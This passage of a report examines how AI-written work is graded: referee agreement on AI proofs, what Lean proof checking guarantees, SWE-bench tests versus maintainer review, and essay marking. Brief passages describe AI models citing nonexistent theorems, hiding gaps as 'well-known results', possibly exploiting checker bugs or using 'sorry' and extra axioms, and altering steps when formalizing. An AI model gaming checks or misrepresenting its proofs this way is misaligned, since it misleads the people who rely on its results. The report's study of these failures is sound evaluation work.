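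For the second batch, in June 2026, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees, three for each of ten problems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Four systems produced 39 solutions, one fewer than planned because of a technical failure. Two or three referees graded each solution at a two-day meeting at Harvard, without knowing which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it. A rating of essentially flawless or minor revisions counted as a pass.

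Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the organizers told them that a proof with an error or gap needed only minor revisions if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to repair it without anyone checking the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof had to get at least "minor revisions", however badly written it was.

The editors' written accounts give the individual recommendations for 24 of the 39 solutions. For 22 of these (92 percent), every referee chose the same category. Both exceptions were solutions by ProofCouncil, a program from an academic team that calls several AI models repeatedly. On a problem in computability theory, one referee found its solution essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions. On a problem about matroids, a type of combinatorial structure, the referees debated whether to ask for major revisions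 or reject the solution. In both cases, the referees still agreed on whether the solution passed or failed. For two more solutions, the editors do not list each rating but report that all three referees found the mathematics correct.

The true rate of agreement is probably lower than 92 percent. Editors may be quicker to mention unanimity than a split, and if the referees split on all 15 other solutions, the figure would be 56 percent. The referees were also in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, although the organizers told them to make their own judgments. And some decisions were easy. Two of the solutions that referees unanimously rejected were attempts to prove something false, and others included a statement that they were incomplete.

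Even so, the specialists had four categories to choose from and still agreed more often than the graders in IMProofBench, who matched on only 56 percent of their scores. The two studies differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but the wording of the question probably contributed. The specialists judged whether someone would need to check a repair, which is a more definite question than how much progress an argument makes, as the IMProofBench graders were asked.

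In two hard cases, the error was in a cited result. For a problem in geometry, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author and deduced the result from it in a few lines. The earlier paper did not contain the theorem, which was essentially the statement to be proved. All three referees noticed, but someone who trusted the citation would have passed the proof. On a problem about random processes, the same model cited a real result but misstated it as holding everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with possible exceptions of probability zero. The proof needed it to hold everywhere. All three referees rejected the proof, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

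In the matroid case, ProofCouncil's solution treated a key claim as a known fact and cited two papers for it, one that covers only a special case and one that is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a long time looking for a way to prove it, and agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They disagreed mainly about how to classify a solution with this gap.

In the third batch, in October 2026, referees marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately. In June, "minor revisions" could mean either a small mathematical slip or a correct proof with missing citations, and the organizers color-coded their results table to show which. Correctness scores now ran from −1 to 1, as *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Wrong answers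 could lose points, so a system that was stuck had a reason not to submit an answer.

ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Anthropic's entry solved three and declined to answer five. First Proof (2026) reported that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and that a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores for exposition. A single overall mark would have combined correctness with citations and exposition. Averages can still hide disagreement between referees, since a correctness score of 0.5 may mean that two referees both had small reservations, or that one gave full marks and the other zero.

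### Why AI proofs are hard to check

Abouzaid and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in the June reports. The AI systems worked out routine steps in meticulous detail but hurried past the difficult ones, sometimes remarking that the claim followed from "standard arguments". One solution included an explanation that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. A referee has to read all of this because a gap could be anywhere, and the amount of detail does not indicate where it is.

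Schmitt and colleagues also found that a wrong answer often contained just one false claim or unjustified assumption, which made the problem much easier and which the model might present as a "well-known result". Several models sometimes took the same shortcut independently, so someone comparing their answers might mistake agreement for confirmation. The models almost never gave up, even on open problems, so graders could infer very little from a model's claim to have a proof.

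*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) argues that proofs are hard to check because most of them, especially those by AI systems, lack two properties: each step has one precise meaning, and the argument is divided into self-contained parts that state what they assume and what they establish. Without such parts, the reader has to keep the entire argument in mind.

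The referees at First Proof ran into both problems. One solution used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees guessed what it meant, and on that reading the proof was correct. They also accepted a solution whose technical arguments were so intertwined that one referee found it very hard to check line by line. None of the solutions to two geometric problems included figures, although mathematicians in those areas rely on them. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about von Neumann algebras.

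These difficulties also affect tests of automated graders. Barkallah and colleagues built one test from the First Proof reports, with 16 solutions and 24 errors that the referees had marked, and another from 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors had later disclosed. If a model finds a real error that a paper's authors never noticed, the test counts it as a false alarm, so Barkallah and colleagues describe their false-alarm figures for the papers as an upper bound.

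Human proofs have never been easy to check either. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians decide that a proof is correct, cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's view that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma in one of his important papers years after publishing it. The error had survived because readers seldom check the technical details of a paper by an author they trust.

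A journal rejected a proof about magic squares by Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, without looking for an error in it. The reviewer explained that claimed proofs of this problem nearly always contain a subtle mistake, that few experts would agree to search for it, and that he should have a computer check the argument. Fukui tried this, and while preparing the last step he discovered that he had assumed something in the manuscript without proving it.

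### What a proof checker guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes far too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use software. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the ones before it.

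As Fukui recounts, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. The proof took up 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the human referees reported that they were "99% certain" of it but couldn't check all the computations. Hales then turned to formal proof, and he and his collaborators completed one in 2014.

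When the kernel accepts a proof, it shows that a particular formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this does not show that the statement captures the intended problem, or that the result is new or important. Within those limits, a checker removes the disagreement found among human graders, because anyone who runs the same check on the same file gets the same result.

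The proof checker itself could contain a mistake. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. The usual protection is to run a proof through several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that they do not share a bug. The same reasoning supports using a panel of graders who make independent mistakes. Breitner went further and wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

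A Lean file can also contain shortcuts. An author can leave out part of a proof with the keyword "sorry", or add an axiom to assume what they were supposed to prove. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard advises readers to run several tests before they trust Lean code written by AI.

This advice followed OpenAI's release of 722 AI mathematics papers in October 2026. About 45 percent of them included some Lean code. Because of a sign error, OpenAI soon withdrew three papers that had no Lean code. A few days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard noted that in many cases people had still not run the tests systematically.

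### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Suppose someone mistranslates this as "no a, b and c satisfy the equation for every n above 2". That version takes only a few lines to prove. Both a and b must be smaller than c, so (a/c)ⁿ + (b/c)ⁿ shrinks as n grows and cannot equal 1 for both n = 3 and n = 4. The real theorem went unproved for more than 350 years. A proof checker would accept a correct proof of either statement, and only someone who knows what Fermat meant can tell which statement is his theorem.

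In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of the real theorem, which its model Claude had written largely on its own in 11 days. Buzzard had begun a five-year project with the same aim in 2024. The proof has more than 13 million lines, according to Fukui, but nobody has to read them to know that the theorem is true. A reader needs to check the statement, which involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, and confirm that the checker accepted a proof of exactly that statement.

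Other statements take far more work to check. The classification of the finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The list has several infinite families and 26 exceptions, and a formal version of the theorem has to define them all correctly. A mistake in a definition could change the theorem without causing an error in the proof.

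The most thorough public check of a formal statement so far was of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had written with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the proof and the statement in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined before there was a proof to judge.

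The communities put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the axioms behind the main theorems, which are only Lean's three standard ones. Several checkers, including Breitner's, accepted the proof. This all happened before anyone had written out the whole argument for human readers.

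A formal proof is less useful as evidence about a written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI had published an argument in ordinary mathematical prose along with a Lean version, and the paper shows that the two do not correspond. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean can change or replace a step that doesn't work, and the kernel will accept the result if the new step is valid.

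If the formal statement matches the theorem, a Lean check shows that the theorem is true, even if the written proof differs from the formal one. But the check isn't enough for a referee who has to judge the written argument, a student who wants to learn from it, or a developer who wants to reward a model for sound reasoning in prose.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve. So no program can translate every possible text faithfully, but specialists may still be able to settle what a particular statement means, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

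### Errors in accepted proofs, and what matters

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read all of it. Mathematicians announced that the proof was complete in 1983, but one case remained open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved it in more than 1,200 pages.

When the classification of finite simple groups was announced as complete in 1983, the theorem was true but its proof was still incomplete. A grader who marks a proof line by line is judging the proof, not whether the theorem is true. The Feit–Thompson theorem, on which the classification depends, has had a complete formal proof since 2012, so that part of the argument no longer depends on human readers.

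In other accepted work, the results themselves were wrong. The Italian school of algebraic geometry, active from the 1880s to the 1930s, based deep theorems on foundations that later mathematicians judged unsound, and Fukui notes that some of its claims were false. Mathematicians had published and celebrated this work before Oscar Zariski and André Weil rebuilt the subject.

Formal checking doesn't show whether a result is important. According to Fukui, editors of leading journals told the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen that they first judge a paper's importance, based on quick opinions, and consider its correctness later. A formal checker can take over much of the work of checking correctness, but it can't judge importance. To convey how important OpenAI's October results were, Leech and colleagues counted how many came from an AI-generated list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

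Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. Alpöge released only code partly because he had not yet mastered the mathematics around his own proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". By Friedman's standard, mathematicians know a result is true only once they have studied the proof and convinced themselves.

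Some benchmarks now rely entirely on a proof checker to judge correctness. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom accept only Lean proofs for 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, so no referee has to read a solution. Of the five AI systems they tested, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the problems and the others solved none. The choice of problems still depended on human judgment, because Bloom picked the 68 from 652 open problems based on how interesting and difficult he thought they were.

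## Code changes

A patch is a set of edits to a program, usually to fix a bug or add a feature. Developers judge patches by running automated tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results, and by having another developer read the edits. In an open-source project, the reader is often a maintainer, who looks after the project and decides whether to merge the patch into the official code. AI benchmarks mostly use tests because a computer can run them on thousands of patches, and nobody has to be paid to read the edits.

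### What tests and reviewers can miss

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives a project's code and a bug report, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the system hasn't seen, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others, called regression tests, passed on the old code and check that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

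Tests, unlike a formal proof checker, cover only the cases someone thought to include. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, using a method that accepts only text. The benchmark tried only one password, the word "secret", so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

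Tests can also be too strict. Another Django bug report described a date picker that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The test requires the date picker to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that doesn't appear in the report. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a developer could reasonably return whatever the user submitted, as the date picker already does for other invalid dates. That patch would fail the test even though it would stop the crash.

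Sometimes the fault is in the software that runs the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment on repairing PHP, a programming language, in which the patched version of PHP was part of the software that judged its own tests.

Reviewers can notice problems that no test covers, such as working code that nobody will be able to maintain. However, they overlook bugs, and they differ in how much untidiness they accept.

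### Would maintainers merge patches that pass?

In March 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study comparing the two kinds of grading. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, all projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. For the main analysis, maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected.

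The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. They didn't know who had written each patch, though they may have guessed. METR told them the patches had passed automated tests and asked them to overlook the lack of new tests, which projects normally expect developers to supply.

Maintainers rejected many patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They also found patches that broke other code or did not fix the reported bug, although all of them had passed the tests. On average, the models' scores from maintainers were 34.9 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests.

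METR also mixed in 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 32 of them (68 percent), so a good patch had roughly a one-in-three chance of rejection. They often rejected patches over a detail and thought most of the rejected ones were close. They rated about 85 percent of all 47 as at least 80 percent of the way to being acceptable.

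To correct for this, METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model whose patches they accepted 34 percent of the time gets a corrected score of 50 percent. The tests passed all 47 human patches, so their scores stay the same. The correction reduces the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2, which implies that the average score was about 57.6 percent by tests and 22.7 percent by maintainers:

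before correction: 57.6 − 22.7 = 34.9

after correction: 57.6 − 22.7 / 0.68 = 24.2

METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. By these averages, maintainers rejected 61 percent of these patches, or 42 percent after the correction.

### How far to trust the correction

METR's correction is the Rogan-Gladen formula for a grader who never accepts a bad patch. It also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. Applying the same formula to METR's averages with other error rates gives these results:

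| Good AI patches wrongly rejected | Bad AI patches wrongly accepted | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (METR's assumption) | 0% | 24 points |
| 20% | 0% | 29 points |
| 45% | 0% | 16 points |
| 61% | 0% | 0 points |
| 32% | 10% | 28 points |

Maintainers may have wrongly rejected good AI patches more often than good human ones. The human patches are part of each project's history, so a maintainer might have recognized some of them. Human developers had also usually revised their work in response to comments before the project merged it, while the AI models had one attempt, so a good AI patch may have been closer to the borderline, where an overly strict reviewer is most likely to reject it. Both effects would mean that the true gap is smaller than 24 points. But there would be no gap only if maintainers wrongly rejected 61 percent of good AI patches, almost twice the rate for human ones.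 Any bad patches they accepted would mean that the true gap is larger.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, under which a patch passed if the maintainer rated it at least 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. The gap was then 23.8 points before correction. Because about 85 percent of human patches met this standard, the correction is smaller and leaves a gap of about 18 points. The conclusion that tests pass more patches than maintainers do therefore doesn't depend on the 68 percent figure.

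The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the 68 percent figure comes from only 47 human patches. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 54 to 80 percent, which would put the corrected gap anywhere from about 15 to 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

No two maintainers reviewed the same patch, so the study has no direct measure of how often they agree. The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the pytest figure may reflect the project, the patches or a strict reviewer.

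The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions matters for forecasts of AI progress, which often use the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR estimated this length for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions, although both estimates require extrapolation. Scores also rose more slowly over time when maintainers graded, but METR calls this evidence weak, and the difference nearly disappears if the analysis includes only models that were the best at their release.

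METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Better instructions or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally use. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the figures don't apply to the models of late 2026.

### Writing the standard down

METR's maintainers each applied their own idea of an acceptable patch. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google, 2025) tested whether graders agree more when they share a written standard. The study used 52 AI patches for five bugs that Google's automatic tools had found. Every patch passed the test that had exposed the bug. Three of the paper's authors read the bug reports and the official fixes, and each wrote a rubric for every bug, listing what a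 valid patch must do. They then marked all 52 patches valid or invalid, once with their own rubrics and once with a colleague's.

With their own rubrics, the three raters reached a kappa of 0.31 (Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two graders). They disagreed about what had caused the bug and about whether a patch could include unnecessary changes, and sometimes one of them had misread the code. Agreement rose for every pair when both used the same person's rubrics:

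| Raters | Kappa, each with own rubrics | Kappa, both with the same rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

Raters often changed their verdict on a patch when they changed rubrics. Each rater's verdicts under the two rubrics agreed with a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49, lower than for any two raters using the same rubric. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be ruled out because nobody graded the patches twice with the same rubric. Even so, the choice of rubric seems to have affected the verdicts more than the choice of rater.

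The three raters then discussed their disagreements and wrote a joint rubric for each bug. Three raters new to the study used these rubrics on the same 52 patches and reached a kappa of 0.66. This is better evidence than the earlier results because the new raters had not written the rubrics. But the original raters had already argued over the same patches, so they knew which points the rubrics needed to settle. The patches also covered only five bugs, so one unusually clear or confusing rubric could change the results considerably.

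Agreement was similar in a larger test with 115 patches for 48 bugs. An AI model drafted the rubrics and developers revised them. Three authors then graded each patch independently, and all three agreed on 81 of the 115 (70.4 percent). Any two of them agreed about 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the judges of competition proofs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60.

Shi and colleagues examined the 34 patches on which raters disagreed. For 15 of them, someone had overlooked a requirement in the rubric. Another 9 involved unnecessary changes, and 8 involved unclear wording in the rubric. Only 2 involved disputes about whether the code worked.

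### Review comments and command lines

Graders agree much less on some questions about code than on others. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that review code and leave comments for the developer. Two software engineers and a technical director labeled each of 60 comments as identifying a known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise. Depending on the pair, two graders chose the same label for 48 to 75 percent of the comments. If all three labels were equally common, that would be a kappa of about 0.22 to 0.63.

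Whether a review comment is useful can depend on facts that are not in the code. In one example, an AI reviewer warned that a change to Django would fail on versions of Python older than 2.7. The warning was useful only if Django still supported those versions. The published label is "noise", but a grader who didn't know which versions Django supported could reasonably have chosen "valid suggestion".

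AI judges had the same difficulty. When three models graded the same comments by GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 rated 95.5 percent of them useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated only 36.6 percent useful. Their estimates of how often the comments found the known bug were much closer, ranging from 21.3 to 25.9 percent. The judges had a description of that bug to check the comments against, but no similar reference for usefulness.

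Graders agree far more closely when they mark exam answers with a detailed rubric. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026), three instructors independently marked 1,200 short answers in which second-year computing students wrote Linux commands. The intraclass correlation was 0.949, so about 95 percent of the variance in marks came from differences between the answers. On questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points, the instructors' marks differed by an average of 0.028 points.

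The instructors had refined their rubric over several terms. It lists accepted solutions to each question, common mistakes, and the marks to deduct for them. The answers were also easy to separate. On average, an instructor gave full marks to 557 answers, zero to 350, and partial marks to only about a quarter of the total. On a set of half-right answers, the same instructors would probably have a lower intraclass correlation. Even with this level of agreement, one instructor failed 39 percent of the students and another 45 percent, because small differences in marks matter near the pass line.

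These were students' answers, not AI outputs, and an intraclass correlation is not comparable with percent agreement. Still, the contrast suggests that graders mostly agree on whether a short command does what the question asked, but agree much less on whether a comment is worth a developer's time.

### A right answer or only a common one

Graders who follow the same rubric will agree even where the rubric is wrong. Shi and colleagues describe a rubric for fixing a bug in which a program reads a variable before giving it a value. The rubric requires a patch to set the right starting value in a particular file, using a particular C++ feature. Every grader who follows it would reject a patch that fixes the bug by setting the same value in another standard way.

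Google may have good reasons to insist on one method, such as keeping its code uniform. In that case the graders are right to reject the patch, but that doesn't mean it fails to fix the bug. An AI judge applied the rubrics to 504 patches that had passed their tests and rejected 219. About 61 percent of the rejections were for breaking a specific requirement in the rubric, and Shi and colleagues note that such a patch might still fix the bug.

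Some rubric requirements were wrong. The rubric required an addition that five patches did not need. The AI judge rejected all five because it expected compilation errors, although they had compiled and passed their tests. Human graders who trusted the rubric could all have made the same mistake.

Developers caught many such problems before grading began. They revised 44 of the 50 AI-drafted rubrics, removing unnecessary requirements from 31 and making 10 less dependent on the details of the official fix. The AI judge recognized 66 percent of the patches that the human raters considered valid when it used the original drafts, and 93 percent when it used the revised rubrics. But the human raters had also used the revised rubrics, so this result partly measures whether the judge and the raters followed the same instructions. An independent check would be to merge the patches and see whether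 the bugs came back.

### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

A benchmark's tests can also depend too closely on the official fix, because developers usually wrote them to confirm that one fix. OpenAI tried to screen out tasks with such flaws when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of those tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that the description left out. For example, the tests for one task load a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the bug report. A patch that does the same job under another name fails before the tests check its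 behavior. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 percent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

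Overly strict tests can also reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting named "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced a setting with that name in a particular version.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. The two reviews differed most on tests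 that were too weak. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the AI-assisted review. The best models had passed 80.3 percent of all tasks, so if 30 percent are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Aggarwal and Hu used two AI models instead of human reviewers to find tasks with overly strict tests. They gave both models each task's description and tests, and counted a task as too strict if both flagged it. This method caught 89 percent of the tasks that earlier human audits had found too strict, and wrongly flagged 4 percent of tasks known to be fine. It flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

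Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the disputed requirements in SWE-bench Verified, and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behavior. Of these, 61 percent now passed. Loosening any test will let some bad patches through, so for comparison they also had the model loosen tests that neither AI judge had flagged, and 29 percent of the failed patches passed. The difference suggests that many of the 2,186 patches were correct, but passing a looser test doesn't prove that a patch is correct.

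Yu and colleagues looked for wrong patches that pass the tests. They used AI to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified, and 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or 20 percent, failed the new ones. The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it from first place to fifth. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found lower rates of wrong patches passing, 7.8 percent in one and 12.75 percent in another. New tests can also be too strict, as Wu and colleagues warn. For example, one bug report leaves it unclear whether a patch has to handle a password stored as a number.

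Both projects regraded 30 leading entries on SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise scores by 7 to 12 points at most, while Yu and colleagues' additional tests lowered them by 14.6 points on average. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so an average score may be roughly right. The rankings are less trustworthy because either change would alter almost every system's rank.

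These findings are also relevant to METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this with 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This result may differ from Aggarwal and Hu's 61 percent because their figure covers only tasks with suspect tests, and because a patch that works may still be too untidy to merge. METR's sample was also small and not random. If maintainers would merge more of the failed patches than METR assumed, the gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than METR estimated.

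## Essays and creative writing

Readers have to grade essays by their own judgment, because essays have no test suite or proof checker. Testing organizations have measured how much readers' grades differ since at least 1950, and have spent much of that time trying to make readers agree. Their experience applies directly to AI-written prose, which people now grade in the same ways.

### Fifty-three readers and 300 papers

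In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, a study published by the Educational Testing Service, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 people grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They had no common standard to follow because the study was designed to show how educated people differ when nobody controls the grading.

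Every essay received at least five different grades, and 94 percent received at least seven of the nine possible grades. These figures overstate the disagreement, because with 53 readers a few unusual opinions are enough to fill the scale. The median correlation between two readers, which doesn't depend on the number of readers, was only 0.31. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take the average of nine such readers to reach a reliability of 0.80.

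Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variability in grades to random error or to preferences peculiar to one reader. The rest reflected substantial agreement about the papers' general merit, along with systematic differences between groups of readers. The researchers used factor analysis to find groups whose grades rose and fell together, and identified five "schools of thought". As Haswell (2014) recounts in *Paul B. Diederich?*, these centered on ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and "flavor", which is roughly the writer's personality on the page.

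Earlier evidence for such schools was thin. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) compared how 20 readers judged 38 essays. They found considerable agreement, plus three weak groupings that they thought might be due to chance.

The five schools disagreed about standards rather than about what the papers contained. Most of the disagreement is harder to classify, because "error or idiosyncratic preference" includes both a tired reader's mistakes and a reader's consistent personal taste. Researchers can separate the two only by having the same reader grade the same paper again.

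Readers in every field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another. This could be because everyone was judging roughly the same merit and the teachers did it with less random error, or because the teachers' tastes lay in the middle.

### How examining bodies raised agreement

Large testing programs give their raters a rubric, sample essays that illustrate each mark, and practice using both. They keep checking the raters during marking. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira) describes how this works in England for GCSEs and A levels, the national exams that pupils usually take at about 16 and 18.

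Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The marking software adds these answers to every examiner's work, and the examiner can't tell which they are. They typically make up about 5 percent of the work. If an examiner's mark differs from the definitive mark by more than a set tolerance, the exam board may offer guidance, require retraining or stop that person from marking.

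For longer answers, some boards also have two examiners mark the same answer without seeing each other's marks. In one system the candidate gets the higher mark unless the two are too far apart, while in another the second examiner is more senior and their mark stands. Tes' *Marking consistency varies across subjects, finds Ofqual* mentions a good practice that boards could adopt more widely, which is to tell examiners whether they award marks for the intended reasons as well as whether the marks are right.

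Trained raters agree far more often than the readers of 1961 did. Rhead and colleagues reviewed international studies of questions worth about six marks, in which exact agreement ranged from 46 to 75 percent. On one test of written English, raters matched the definitive mark 65 to 75 percent of the time. For reading and writing tasks scored on a nine-point scale, the range was 55 to 72 percent.

Raters were within one mark of each other 87 to 98 percent of the time, but much of that agreement could arise by chance, as with the IMProofBench scores for research mathematics.

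Data from England in summer 2017 contain 16.4 million comparisons between two marks for the same answer. Rhead and colleagues used them to estimate how likely a candidate was to get the grade that the definitive marks would have given. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers* reports the same pattern in earlier results, with about 95 percent for French, 85 percent for physics and just over 50 percent for English literature.

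A one-mark difference changes a candidate's grade only near a grade boundary, and it does so more often when the boundaries are close together. A probability of 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that examiners misjudge half of the essays. In every qualification, candidates had a better than 95 percent chance of getting the definitive grade or an adjacent one.

Inexperience is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement, since England's examiners average 10 years of examining and 20 years of teaching, according to the exams regulator, Ofqual. Rhead and colleagues point instead to "legitimate differences" in how examiners apply a mark scheme to subjective questions. Exam boards record only one mark, the definitive mark, as correct, so any other defensible mark counts as an error. The definitive mark may also be wrong when most examiners choose a different one.

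The remaining disagreement also limits the measured accuracy of essay-scoring software, which developers usually compare with human marks using weighted kappa. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives the highest weighted kappa a perfect scorer could reach on a given set of human marks. Suppose two raters are equally good, and each rater's marks have a variance of 10, of which 7 comes from the essays' true scores. The raters' weighted kappa with each other is about 7/10, or 0.70. A scorer that always gave the true score would have a weighted kappa of about 2 × 7 / (10 + 7), or 0.82, with either rater.

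### The rater and the topic

Raters can agree about an essay without knowing how well its author writes, because a student may do well on one topic and badly on the next. Even careful marking of a single essay cannot reveal this variation. Generalizability studies measure it by having the same people write on several topics and several raters mark the essays. They then divide up the variance in marks much as the Stanford AIMS Lab formula does for AI systems, with writers in place of systems and topics in place of tasks.

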